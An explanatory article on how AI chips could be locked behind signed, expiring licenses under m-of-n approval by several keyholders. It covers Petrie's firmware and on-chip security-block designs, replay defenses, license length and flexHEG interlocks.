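# Threshold cryptography and m-of-n authorization for licensing AI chip workloads

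## Why an AI chip might need several signatures before it runs

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialized for training and running artificial intelligence models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for data centers. Researchers who study how governments might control AI have proposed chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a license, a digitally signed message that lets a chip do a stated amount of work or run until a stated limit. The scheme is usually called offline licensing, and the chip needs no internet connection because a license can reach it by any channel. A further proposal is to divide the power to issue licenses among several independent bodies, so that no single one can approve a large AI workload. Companies that safeguard cryptocurrency already divide signing power this way, but for AI chips the arrangement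 has only been proposed.

### Why large workloads need thousands of chips

A lock on a chip gives control over AI only if AI developers cannot do without the chips. The largest models need very many of them, partly because of memory limits. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) describes the mainstream GPU as having enormous arithmetic throughput but too little memory to hold a modern model. Operators therefore spread one model over a group of chips, which pass intermediate results to each other.

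Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips running for weeks. Training is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip performing 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, roughly the peak rating of Nvidia's H100 at 16-bit precision, would need more than 600 years to do that. Ten thousand such chips would need a little over three weeks at peak speed, and longer in practice because real clusters run below peak. Belfield thought a run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's was possible by 2030, using tens of millions of H100-class chips drawing 5 gigawatts. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written by researchers for Mint, estimates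 that training at a scale well beyond OpenAI's Astra, a leading model of 2026, would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

Such quantities are why policy researchers look to hardware. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, while chips are physical objects that only a handful of companies know how to make. A government can count and withhold them. The paper also recommends exempting small-scale computing from such controls.

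### What a valid signature proves

A licensed chip uses digital signatures to tell genuine licenses from forged ones. The signer generates two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. To sign a message M, the signer feeds M and the private key into a signing procedure, which returns a short string of data σ, the signature. Anyone can then check the signature by feeding M, σ and the public key into a verification procedure, which returns yes or no. A signature made this way always passes. Without the private key, nobody can in practice produce a signature that passes for a new message, even after collecting many earlier signatures. If a chip's owner changes a license from 1,000 hours to 9,000, the check fails.

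This suits a chip in an untrusted owner's hands, because the chip stores only the public key. An owner who cut the chip open and read that key could not use it to sign licenses, though one who replaced it with his own key could sign licenses the chip would accept. The chip can also check a signature without contacting anyone. *Agora* (2026) describes a network that links computers over the internet to train a language model together. A central authorizer issues a signed credential to each computer it admits, and the other computers verify the credential without contacting the authorizer.

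A valid signature proves little more than that someone used the private key on exactly this message. It doesn't show when the message was signed, so last year's signature would still pass this year unless the license is tied to a single request, usually by a number used once, or nonce. The signature also doesn't identify the person who used the key. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes that, for keys inside processors, a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still in authorized use or an attacker has extracted it. The same is true of a licensing key. If a license says that the chips will train a weather model, the signature shows that the keyholder approved those words, but a separate mechanism is needed to check what the chips actually run.

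### One key, one decision-maker

With today's chips, whoever operates the data center decides what runs there. A license requirement gives part of that decision to whoever signs the license. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the basic version, in which chips perform operations only if they have a license, which policymakers could use to enforce safety rules. Sastry and colleagues sketch a possible system in which a regulator periodically renews the license, the chip's producer administers it, and a chip whose license has expired slows down or stops. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre, who wants governments to cap the computation that goes into AI, notes that the company selling the chips would have this control by default.

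If one body holds the only key for signing chip licenses, it can approve or refuse any workload alone. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model for governing AI agents with signed compute licenses, says the signing key "is the locus of governance authority." A regulator under political pressure could approve a dangerous training run, and a thief with a copy of the key could approve anything. The power to refuse is just as concentrated. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, a US export control order in 2026 told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and British customers lost access without warning. The order did not involve chip licenses, but a government that alone held a licensing key could similarly block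 workloads on other people's hardware without going through the company that runs the models.

Lawmakers have so far leaned toward single decision-makers. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a US bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the throttling or shutdown of models that cost $100 million or more to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. According to *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), the holder of such a switch need not own the system it stops, and a switch at the level of physical infrastructure may cut off one chip or a whole data center.

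Building chips that are useless for the forbidden purpose avoids the question of who signs. *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, a Nautilus interview with two proponents of this approach, describes their proposal that factories stop making chips suited to training and instead make chips that efficiently run existing models. The restriction would then be fixed at the factory for the life of the chip. Licensing leaves the hardware capable of everything and lets someone decide case by case, which is more flexible but requires choosing who decides.

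### The m-of-n rule

Under an m-of-n rule, any m of n keyholders can approve, but fewer cannot. A keyholder is a person or body that controls a private key or a share of one.

Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three of five keyholders can authorize a workload. The five might be the chip's maker, a national regulator, a second country's regulator, an independent auditor and an international agency. Each generates its own pair of keys and keeps the private one secret. Every chip leaves the factory with the five public keys and the number 3 stored in it. A developer who wants to train a model on 20,000 chips for sixty days sends its request to all five keyholders. If the maker, the auditor and the second regulator agree, each signs the same license. The chip checks every signature against its stored keys, rejects those that fail, and counts how many different keyholders remain.

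| Signatures that arrive with the license | Keyholders counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maker, auditor, second regulator | 3 | The chip runs |
| Maker, auditor | 2 | The chip stays locked |
| Maker twice, auditor once | 2 | The chip stays locked |
| Maker, auditor, and a forgery in the agency's name | 2 | The chip stays locked |
| All five | 5 | The chip runs |

Any three of the five keyholders, ten possible groups in all, could have approved this license, so no single keyholder is indispensable. A thief would need three private keys, from organizations that presumably guard them in different ways. If a fire destroys two of the keys, the holders of the other three can still license chips. The smallest group that can prevent approval, called the blocking set, has n − m + 1 members, which here is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3. Raising m increases the number of keyholders needed to approve a license and decreases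 the number needed to block one. With m = 1, any keyholder can approve alone, and with m = 5, any keyholder can block alone.

The chip in this example receives a list of separate signatures, an arrangement called multisignature. The keyholders could instead hold shares of one private key and jointly produce a single signature that looks like an ordinary one. With this method, called a threshold signature, the chip stores one public key and doesn't need to count signatures. Threshold signatures are in commercial use. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, lists them as the most widely deployed blockchain application of multi-party computation, a family of protocols in which several parties compute a result without showing each other their inputs.

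In either form, the rule ensures that enough keys were used, but not that the keyholders judged independently. If three of the five keyholders take orders from the same government, that government decides alone, and the chip cannot detect this.

### How the proposal developed

The most cited version of this idea comes from Sastry and colleagues, who described it in February 2024 as a way to prevent risky training runs. Several parties would share control over a metaphorical "start switch", with digital votes and vetoes over how large amounts of computing power are used. Chips would begin processing a workload only after all parties had cryptographically signed it. Government regulators, independent auditors or an international body might hold the control rights. Sastry and colleagues call this a "future-oriented, speculative proposal" that may be justified only in extreme scenarios, and they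 disagreed about which of the report's mechanisms, if any, were desirable.

Their precedent was the permissive action link, a security system on nuclear weapons that, as they describe it, requires several authorized people to unlock a weapon. It shows that states will accept a technical lock on their own most dangerous equipment when an error or a rogue officer could be catastrophic. It is a weaker precedent for AI than it might seem, because AI chips earn money only while they run, private companies own most of them, and the proposed keyholders could be rivals. A nuclear weapon stays locked in the custody of one military, and the people who hold the codes serve the same state.

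Sastry and colleagues also gave the main objection to their own proposal. Spreading control makes it harder for a lone actor to endanger everyone else, but if every party must sign, each has great power because it can refuse. They cite cases in which well-meant veto rights blocked progress toward the goals they were supposed to serve. Secrecy is a second difficulty, because keyholders cannot judge a training run they know nothing about, and the developer may regard the details as trade secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might one day let a developer prove selected facts about a run, though Sastry and colleagues offer this as a subject for research.

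A July 2024 memo on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, proposed compliance rules inside chips that could be changed without new hardware, with several parties renewing the rules together through multisignature contracts. Belfield later included multiparty control in a proposed treaty on advanced chips modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and called it "akin to distributing a veto." He intended it partly to discourage smuggling, since a diverted chip is of little use if it cannot get approval. He listed it alongside remote enforcement, in which a chip depends on continuing certificates from one counterparty.

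Aguirre described a looser version in a 2025 footnote. He imagined a governor licensing small increments of training or use, so that withholding the next license turns a model off, and added that chips could require signed messages from "N of M different governors". (His N is the m of m-of-n.) The all-party rule of Sastry and colleagues and of Belfield gives each participant a full veto, whereas Aguirre's lets the others go ahead when a minority refuses. This greatly weakens the veto objection, but participants in the minority have to live with approvals they opposed, and a state that joined mainly to be able to stop its rivals may not accept that.

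### Authorization, encryption and measurement

Signing determines whether a workload may run. Security technology on AI chips is also used to control who can read data and to establish how much computation took place, and these uses are easily confused with signing.

Encryption controls who can read data. The Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the company OPAQUE that Help Net Security covered, keeps a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) encrypted until a server proves that it meets conditions the model's builder has approved. A key broker checks the proof and only then releases the decryption key. This protects the model from the customer, but it doesn't limit the customer's use of the same chips for other models. A license, by contrast, doesn't need to be encrypted to work.

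In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensing coil around a GPU's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, trained models or ran them. A statistical model fitted only to permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of time windows containing prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways. When an operator hid training by alternating it with declared work, the monitor caught all 188 episodes, after a median of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The monitor can detect violations but does not stop them, and incomplete or corrupt recordings of the permitted work can undermine it.

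Authorization depends on measurement in one respect, because a chip can enforce a license for a stated amount of work only if it counts that work. Licensing designs therefore give the chip a usage allowance, a counter that goes up when the chip receives a license and down as it computes. In the *Resourced Authority* design, keyholders decide slowly and online, while the chip quickly meters its own work against the licensed budget offline.

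### Has anyone built it?

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) surveyed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rated each as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Multiparty control of training runs got the lowest rating, speculative, which Ansari reserves for concepts without a clear path to implementation. Ansari writes, "No prototype exists." Ansari rates single-authority licensing as near-term if it is built on existing commercial security hardware, but says a version able to resist a nation-state with physical access still requires research and development.

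The cryptography is unlikely to explain the gap between those ratings, since it is already in commercial use elsewhere. Ansari leaves open how to manage the keys, what happens when a signatory does not respond, who chooses the signatories, and how much delay the approvals would add before training starts. The first three are largely organizational problems. The delay may matter little if keyholders approve a run of several weeks once, but much more if thousands of chips need new licenses every few hours. Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work and used the more conservative assessment wherever sources disagreed, so they cannot rule out private work inside a chip company.

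No public prototype seems to have appeared between Ansari's survey in April 2026 and early December. The nearest published work is a software experiment from October. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) applies k-of-n signing, another name for m-of-n, to decisions about AI agents. Its test registered three signers and ran seven scenarios of 1,000 decisions each. The program refused every decision with too few signatures and caught an attempt to count one signer's key twice. This confirms that the counting logic follows its specification, which is the easy part. The test used no chips and only simulated signers, so it did not show how signers with their own interests would behave or whether their keys would be safe from theft.

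## Licenses that expire: how a chip decides whether it may run

Requiring a minimum number of signatures controls a chip only if the chip cannot run without them. The proposals for AI chips therefore keep the chip off by default and use a license to turn it on for a limited amount of work.

In January 2024, two American research organizations proposed operating licenses for AI chips that expire unless renewed. One of the proposals, *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, Center for a New American Security), called for a security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless it had up-to-date firmware (the built-in software that starts the chip) and, where required, a current license. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the license periodically, rather like a software product key. The report's main proposed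 near-term use was export control, since a government could let the license lapse if it found that the owner had acquired the chip illegally.

Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation called their version offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes the RAND scheme as having three parts: a license that states how much work the chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip when it has no valid license. Critics soon treated the two proposals as one. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) compared licensing with a limit on how many chips can work together, and judged the limit much narrower and less controversial. Licensing does reach further, because it applies to a chip whatever its owner is doing with it.

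### Why the chip stops by default

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a deadman's switch, in which the chip works only while fresh authorization keeps arriving. An owner who isolates the chip therefore also cuts off its supply of licenses. A chip that ran until it received an "off" command would be less trouble for honest owners, but Petrie explains that nobody could reliably get the command to a chip that is in an unknown place, behind physical shielding and off the internet. An owner who expected a shutdown order could unplug a cable.

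A stolen chip would then run only until it used up its allowance. To get more, thieves and smugglers would have to keep filing false applications, and a regulator could stop licensing any chips its inspectors found missing from a data center.

The drawback is that a breakdown, such as a broken network or a lost signing key, also stops a chip once its allowance is used up. Ansari's survey left open what happens when a signatory does not respond. With expiring licenses, a missing response counts as a refusal by default, so under a 3-of-5 rule, three keyholders who never reply stop the chip.

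### Petrie's firmware design, from power-on to halt

The most detailed public protocol is in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024). Petrie looked for the simplest version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, including to chips it had already sold. A license in this design is a small file containing the number of clock cycles it allows, the ID of the chip it is for, and an ID of its own. The regulator signs the file with its private key.

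1. On power-up, the chip checks that its manufacturer signed the firmware. It then searches its non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, for a license.
2. It compares the device ID in the license with its own. Without this check, an owner could copy one license onto thousands of chips.
3. It compares the license ID with the highest ID it has already used, and accepts only a higher one.
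4. It checks that the allowance is a reasonable number. A negative one, for example, fails.
5. It verifies the signature, using the regulator's public key, which the firmware contains.
6. If it finds no license that passes, it reports an error, asks for more licenses and refuses to compute.
7. If a license passes, the chip records the license ID as used and then adds the allowance to its meter.
8. As it runs, it lowers the meter with each clock cycle it records. At zero it halts and goes back to looking for a license.

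An m-of-n rule would change only the fifth step, where the chip would check several signatures or one threshold signature. To guard against a leaked key, Petrie suggested requiring several regulators to sign each license, or a fraction of them such as two-thirds. The design relies on the owner being unable to load altered firmware, which could replace the regulator's key or skip the check.

In the seventh step, the chip records the license in memory and confirms that the write succeeded before it adds the allowance. If it added the allowance first, an owner who blocked the write could use the same license again.

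Petrie chose clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock, because they are close to usage time, every AI chip can count them, and the aim was only to switch chips on or off. A chip probably has several clocks, so it could also compare them to detect tampering. RAND's longer list of things to meter included arithmetic operations, data moved to memory, traffic between chips and energy, some of which could help distinguish kinds of workload. A cycle count can't do that, and a chip that sits at full clock speed waiting for data uses up its license as fast as one training a model.

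Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles and gives no clock speed. At 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, which is typical of a data-center GPU, it would last

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would do about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP in that time. By Belfield's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, training GPT-4 would take about 34,000 such licenses, or between three and four per chip in a cluster of 10,000. The developer would have to request more licenses during the run, which would give the keyholders a chance to stop it partway through.

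Getting licenses to the chips is the easy part. Petrie proposed that the regulator decide whether to grant a license and the chip manufacturer distribute the files from its existing servers, and thought requests might be sent by email. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) adds that someone could carry licenses into an isolated data center on physical media. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version about six. More than two years later, Ansari still rated such licensing as only near-term.

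### Two defenses against using a license twice

If an owner could reuse the same license on a chip every week, one license would last forever. Petrie's design prevents this with license IDs that only go up. A chip that has used license 41 will accept license 42 but reject 41 and any lower number.

This works only if the owner cannot change the number the chip remembers. Owners can usually write to standard flash memory, so it is a poor place to store that number. Having the chip sign the number doesn't solve the problem, because an owner could copy the memory while it held 40, use license 41, and then restore the old copy, whose signature would still be valid.

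Petrie prefers to store the count in the chip's eFuses, tiny fuses that a circuit can blow but never restore. Chips already use eFuses to record the oldest firmware version they will accept. An intact fuse stands for 0 and a blown one for 1. An ordinary binary counter does not work, because going from 1 to 2 changes 01 to 10, and a blown fuse can't return to 0. The simplest way to count is to blow one fuse for each license.

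However, fuses may be scarce. Petrie guessed that an existing chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits, but could not determine the number for Nvidia's H100 from public documents. To last five years of continuous use, each license would have to cover about 18 days with 100 spare bits, or two months with 30. A chip designed for licensing could include more, and Petrie later estimated that 2,000 one-time bits would be enough for daily licenses over five years.

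Restarts use up fuses faster, because a chip that loses power also loses its remaining allowance, and the fuse for that license has already blown. If a chip restarts 20 times in five years, at random moments, each restart wastes half a license on average, and 100 fuses last the five years only if each license covers about 20 days. To keep the balance through a power cut, the chip would need rewritable memory that its owner can't alter. Once the last fuse has blown, the chip can't record another license, so a regulator would have to make the final one very large or accept that the chip will stop working when that license runs out.

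A nonce removes the need for a permanent record. Each time the chip starts up or uses up its allowance, it generates a request containing a new random number, the nonce. The owner sends the request to the regulator, which signs and returns it. The chip accepts only a signature on its latest nonce, so it rejects licenses issued for earlier ones. Petrie's 2025 design uses 128-bit nonces, which have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If a million chips each generated two a day for five years, they would use 3.65 × 10⁹ nonces, and the chance that a new one matched any earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁹.

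The chance is that small only if the numbers are random. An attacker who could make the generator repeat numbers could reuse old licenses, and Petrie concedes that the integrity of random number generators can be hard to verify. Combining several sources of randomness makes this attack harder.

The larger drawback of nonces is that a chip cannot restart until it receives a reply from outside. With rising license IDs, a regulator can send several licenses ahead, and a chip that loses power takes the next one from memory. With nonces, a power failure in a cluster of 20,000 chips produces 20,000 new requests, and the cluster stays down until the replies arrive. A regulator's computer could sign immediately for chips it had already approved, but under an m-of-n rule at least m keyholders' systems have to be reachable at that moment. Nonces also have to be sent out of the data center, which operators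 of isolated sites may not like, while rising IDs only require bringing license files in.

For existing chips, the choice may depend on how many fuses they have left. In 2024, Petrie proposed the nonce as the fallback for chips without secure spare memory. Petrie's 2025 design for new chips uses it as the main method.

### How long a license should last

A chip that is refused a new license keeps running until its current one expires, and then through any unused licenses its owner has saved. If R is the time left on the current license, L the length of a license and k the number of saved licenses, the chip can run for R + kL after the keyholders stop signing. The worst case is a refusal just after the chip has loaded a new license, when R equals L.

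The table gives this calculation for a chip in constant use over five years. The last column is for 10,000 such chips, each running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. It shows how much computation they could still do in the worst case with nothing in reserve, as a share of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4.

| License length | Licenses over five years | Longest run after refusal | The same with three licenses in reserve | Share of GPT-4's training |
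|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,826 | 1 day | 4 days | 4% |
| 7 days | 261 | 7 days | 28 days | 30% |
| 18.3 days | 100 | 18.3 days | 73 days | 79% |
| 30 days | 61 | 30 days | 120 days | 130% |

With only 100 fuses, a cluster of this size could finish most of a GPT-4-sized training run after the keyholders refused it new licenses. On average it would get less done, because a refusal at a random moment would leave the chips with half their allowance. The delay also matters less for the largest projects, because a run that takes hundreds of thousands of chips several months cannot finish in 18 days. But a refusal in the last weeks of training would come too late, and a dangerous model that has already finished training could keep running for all 18 days.

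Shorter licenses would fix this but make the system less reliable. If licenses last a day, a network failure that takes two days to repair stops every chip behind it. Petrie recommends licenses that last days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. A million chips on daily licenses generate about 12 requests a second. A computer can easily sign that many, but a committee can't, so people would have to decide about owners or projects in advance and leave the individual licenses to software. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* lists the size of a license among its open research questions.

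Chip owners can undo the benefit of short licenses by saving them up. Under the rising-ID design, an owner who receives a license every week and leaves the chip switched off for ten weeks has ten licenses saved, enough to run for 70 days after the regulator stops issuing them. The owner loses ten weeks of computing time, which might deter a cloud company but not a government that expects to be cut off.

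Petrie proposes requiring proof that a chip has used its earlier licenses before issuing more. The chip can provide this through device attestation, in which it reports facts about its own state, here the licenses it has used, and signs the report with a private key. The manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys. The chip records a license as used when it loads it, so a regulator that allows one license in reserve sends number 43 only after the chip has reported loading number 42. An owner cannot get around this by loading licenses early, because in Petrie's design the chip loads the next license only at power-up or when the current one runs out, and a restart discards whatever is left of the current license. With one weekly license in reserve, a chip can run for at most two weeks after the regulator refuses to issue another.

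Proof of use puts a secret back on the chip. Checking a license takes only a public key, but the chip signs its usage reports with a private key, and an owner who extracted that key could sign false reports and build up a reserve of unused licenses. Nonces limit hoarding without any such secret, because a license cannot exist before the chip has requested it. But if a chip accepts new licenses while it still has allowance left, its owner can accumulate allowance by requesting licenses often, so either the chip or the regulator has to cap the total.

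### What happens at expiry

In Petrie's 2024 design, the chip refuses all computation when its license runs out. Other designs let the chip continue at reduced capacity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes throttling a single function, such as memory transfers, or all of them, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would accept either an automatic shutdown or a severe slowdown. A slowdown does less harm to an owner whose license lapsed because of a network fault, since the chip could still save unfinished work.

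How slow an expired chip must be depends on how many chips its owner has. Suppose an expired chip keeps 1% of its speed. A cluster of 10,000 expired chips would then do the work of 100, and a GPT-4-sized training run would take more than six years. A million expired chips would do the work of 10,000 and could finish the same run in a little over three weeks, assuming they could work together efficiently. Stopping expired chips entirely avoids this problem.

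Companies already sell hardware whose functions depend on a license. Intel On Demand requires customers to buy licenses to unlock certain functions of Intel's Xeon server processors, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* cites it as a licensing system already in commercial use. Nvidia licenses the software that divides a GPU among several virtual machines (simulated computers that share hardware). According to Nvidia's *Licensing* documentation, a virtual machine that starts without a license runs at full performance for 20 minutes. After that, its computing speed drops to an idle level until it obtains a valid license. A machine that loses contact with the license server also slows down if it does not reconnect within a grace period.

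These products show that customers will tolerate hardware that checks for a license, but they were built for customers who mostly intend to pay. CNAS warns that commercial security features are not typically designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Nvidia enforces its rule in software, and its grace period begins again at every start. If an AI chip had such a grace period, an owner who wanted to evade control could restart it every 19 minutes and never need a license. Petrie's design prevents this by giving a chip no grace period at power-up, so it must find a valid license before it can run workloads.

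## Building the license check into the chip's circuits

Petrie's 2024 design checks licenses in firmware, at one place on the chip. An owner who got past that check, for example by disturbing the chip electrically at the right instant, could use the whole chip without a license. Two designs from 2025 move the check into hardware. Petrie's follow-up spreads thousands of small checking circuits across the chip. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, instead put a separate processor in charge of the check and seal that processor in an enclosure with the chip.

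### Ten thousand locks on one chip

Petrie calls the small circuits security blocks. Each one checks its own licenses and controls logic the chip needs, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. Petrie's minimum example is a switch that reads the first bit of an address and sends the data left for 0 and right for 1. Because many functions would work, designers can put the blocks wherever there is time to spare within a clock cycle.

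A block that controls such a switch works as follows.

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and the switch does nothing.
2. A small oscillator circuit in the block generates a random 128-bit nonce.
3. A processor elsewhere on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the owner passes them to the keyholders.
4. If the keyholders approve, they sign a license for that nonce and send it back the same way.
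5. The block checks the signature. A license for another block, or for an earlier nonce, fails.
6. If the license passes, the block raises its allowance by a set amount and the switch starts working.
7. Each use of the switch lowers the allowance by one. At zero the switch stops until the block receives a license for a new nonce.

A disabled switch misroutes data, so the chip's results are wrong. Nothing between the block and the keyholders needs protection, because an owner who intercepts the messages can delay or corrupt them but can't forge a signature. The allowance counts uses of one switch, so the busiest blocks run out first, and whoever issues the licenses has to take those blocks into account.

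Petrie estimated the size of a block from published circuits for its parts. The largest part verifies signatures made with ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm, and takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate, and with the smaller parts included, a block comes to roughly 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ (80 × 10⁹) = 0.5% of them.

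Having so many blocks multiplies the number of nonces. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, at two licenses per block a day, would use 3.65 × 10¹³ nonces in five years. The chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches one of those is about 10⁻²⁵. (Petrie's footnote gives 1,000 blocks per chip, but its total matches 10,000.) If someone hoping to reuse an old license drew a new nonce in all ten billion blocks every second for five years, the chance of any match would be about one in six million, and a match would unlock only one block.

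Renewal traffic is a more practical problem. Petrie estimates that each chip sends out about 10 kB of nonces per renewal. Security staff at an isolated data center couldn't tell whether secrets were leaving with the nonces, because random numbers look just like encrypted data. With one 16-byte nonce per block, a chip with 1,000 blocks would send 16 kB and one with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kB, so Petrie's estimate fits the smaller number better. Daily licenses for a million chips of 10,000 blocks would also require about 116,000 signatures a second, compared with 12 for Petrie's firmware design. Under an m-of-n rule, at least m keyholders would each have to keep up that rate, unless one signature could cover a batch of nonces.

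### Why the key is part of the wiring

Petrie stores the public key in mask ROM, a memory whose contents are part of the circuit pattern the factory prints on the chip. The key could instead be written after manufacture into antifuses, tiny connections that start open and close permanently under high voltage. But then someone could write the wrong key, by mistake or on purpose, and whoever held the matching private key could license the chip.

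Building the public key into the circuit reveals no secret. The block holds no other key, because a design based on nonces does not require signed usage reports.

The drawback of mask ROM is that the key can never change. Every chip made from the same set of masks (the stencils for the circuit pattern) has the same key, which the keyholders must create before production starts. Petrie also recommends giving different batches of chips different keys, so that one theft doesn't unlock all of them. With mask ROM, that means altering a mask for each batch, which makes small batches expensive.

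### Blocks that fail in different ways

All the blocks described so far use the same random number generator design and signature algorithm. If either had a hidden flaw, an attacker could exploit it in every block. Petrie therefore suggests mixing in blocks with different dependencies.

A block can avoid relying on a random number generator, which might be faulty or rigged, by building its nonce from a fixed block number and a count of the licenses it has used. It stores the count in antifuses, much as Petrie's firmware design stores it in eFuses, so each nonce is new without being random. Writing to the antifuses requires a high voltage from outside the block, however, and Petrie concedes that an attacker might disable the source. The block would then have to refuse any license it could not record.

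A large enough quantum computer could break ECDSA by working out the private key from the public one. Symmetric cryptography, in which both sides hold the same secret key, is much less vulnerable to quantum computers. In this variant, the factory writes a 256-bit secret into the block's antifuses, and the license is a response computed from the nonce and that secret with the AES-256 cipher. This puts secrets back on the chip, but if each block has its own, a thief who extracts one can license only that block. The larger risk is that someone steals the keyholders' copy. Secrets for a million chips with 10,000 such blocks each would fit in 320 GB, and anyone who stole that file could license every chip. An m-of-n rule would also be awkward, because a keyholder who knew a block's only secret could approve alone.

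Petrie says that tens of thousands of these blocks would take up less than 1% of a chip. The estimate is based on an area of 20 square micrometers for an AES circuit built on an older manufacturing process. That figure is probably a misprint, because an area that small fits only a few dozen gates and AES needs well over a thousand.

The last variant uses no cryptography, in case the algorithms or the circuits that run them turn out to be unsound. The factory writes 10,000 secret bits into the block. Each nonce picks out 50 of them, and a valid license has to list those 50 correctly. Every license reveals the bits it lists, so Petrie would renew these blocks monthly and allows for about 100 licenses in five years. These would reveal at most 5,000 bits. An attacker who had recorded them all would know about 25 of the 50 bits in a new request and would need about 2²⁵ guesses for the rest. If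 the block accepts one guess a second, that takes about a year and unlocks one block for a month.

Guessing the unknown bits takes hours instead of a year if a block issues a new nonce on demand. About one request in 2,100 has 13 or fewer unknown bits. An owner who asked for a new nonce every second would find such a request in about 36 minutes and could try all 8,192 combinations in a little over two hours. Requiring a full restart of the chip before the block changes its nonce would prevent this, because the restart also wipes the allowance of every other block.

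Using all these kinds of block would make a chip harder to unlock without a license, but also more likely to fail. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one failed block. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could stop legitimate work but expects the industry's usual circuit-testing methods to contain the risk.

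### The guarantee processor and the interlock

A flexHEG device puts the license check outside the AI chip's own logic. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a small general-purpose computer, the guarantee processor, sits between the chip and everything outside it and can read the data and instructions that pass. The processor's design would ideally be open source, so that rival governments could inspect it for back doors. Because it runs firmware, the same hardware could require a license for all work, only for work above a certain size, or for none.

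In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe how the processor would enforce a license. It measures how long the chip has run, using a protected clock or a cycle counter, and blocks the chip if too much time passes without a new license. The license can also name the oldest firmware version it permits, so an owner who refuses a rule change loses the use of the chip when the current license runs out. New firmware needs valid signatures from k of n listed parties. An update can change the list, so if one party dissolves or loses its key, the others can replace it, which wouldn't be possible if the public keys were part of the wiring.

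The license check fails if data can reach the chip by a route that bypasses it. Petrie and Aarne therefore put the guarantee processor, or a buffer it controls, on the chip's main data path, and call this component an interlock. By holding data back, the interlock can stop the chip without damaging it, and it doesn't rely on the chip's inner workings being trustworthy.

The interlock has to keep up with the traffic, which should also be encrypted if it leaves the enclosure. The table shows three places where an interlock could go in an H100 system. The last column gives Petrie and Aarne's rough estimate of the encryption work as a share of the chip's computing capacity, assuming 75 simple operations per byte.

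| Data path | Traffic | Encryption work |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 GB a second | about 11% |
| Fast links between neighboring chips (NVLink) | 900 GB a second | about 3% |
| Connection toward the wider network (PCIe) | 128 GB a second | about 0.5% |

In practice, dedicated encryption circuits would do this work. The estimate leaves out any delay the interlock adds, and Ansari still lists the performance lost by passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor as an open engineering question.

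The license check is cheapest and easiest to install on the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the rest of the data center. Petrie and Aarne think outside developers could most plausibly start there. Data center operators can already swap these cards, and current ones handle up to 100 GB a second and include encryption circuits. But chips in the same rack exchange data over NVLink without using the card, so an owner without a license could still run a model that fits in one rack. A check on the network card therefore restricts large clusters much better than it restricts single chips.

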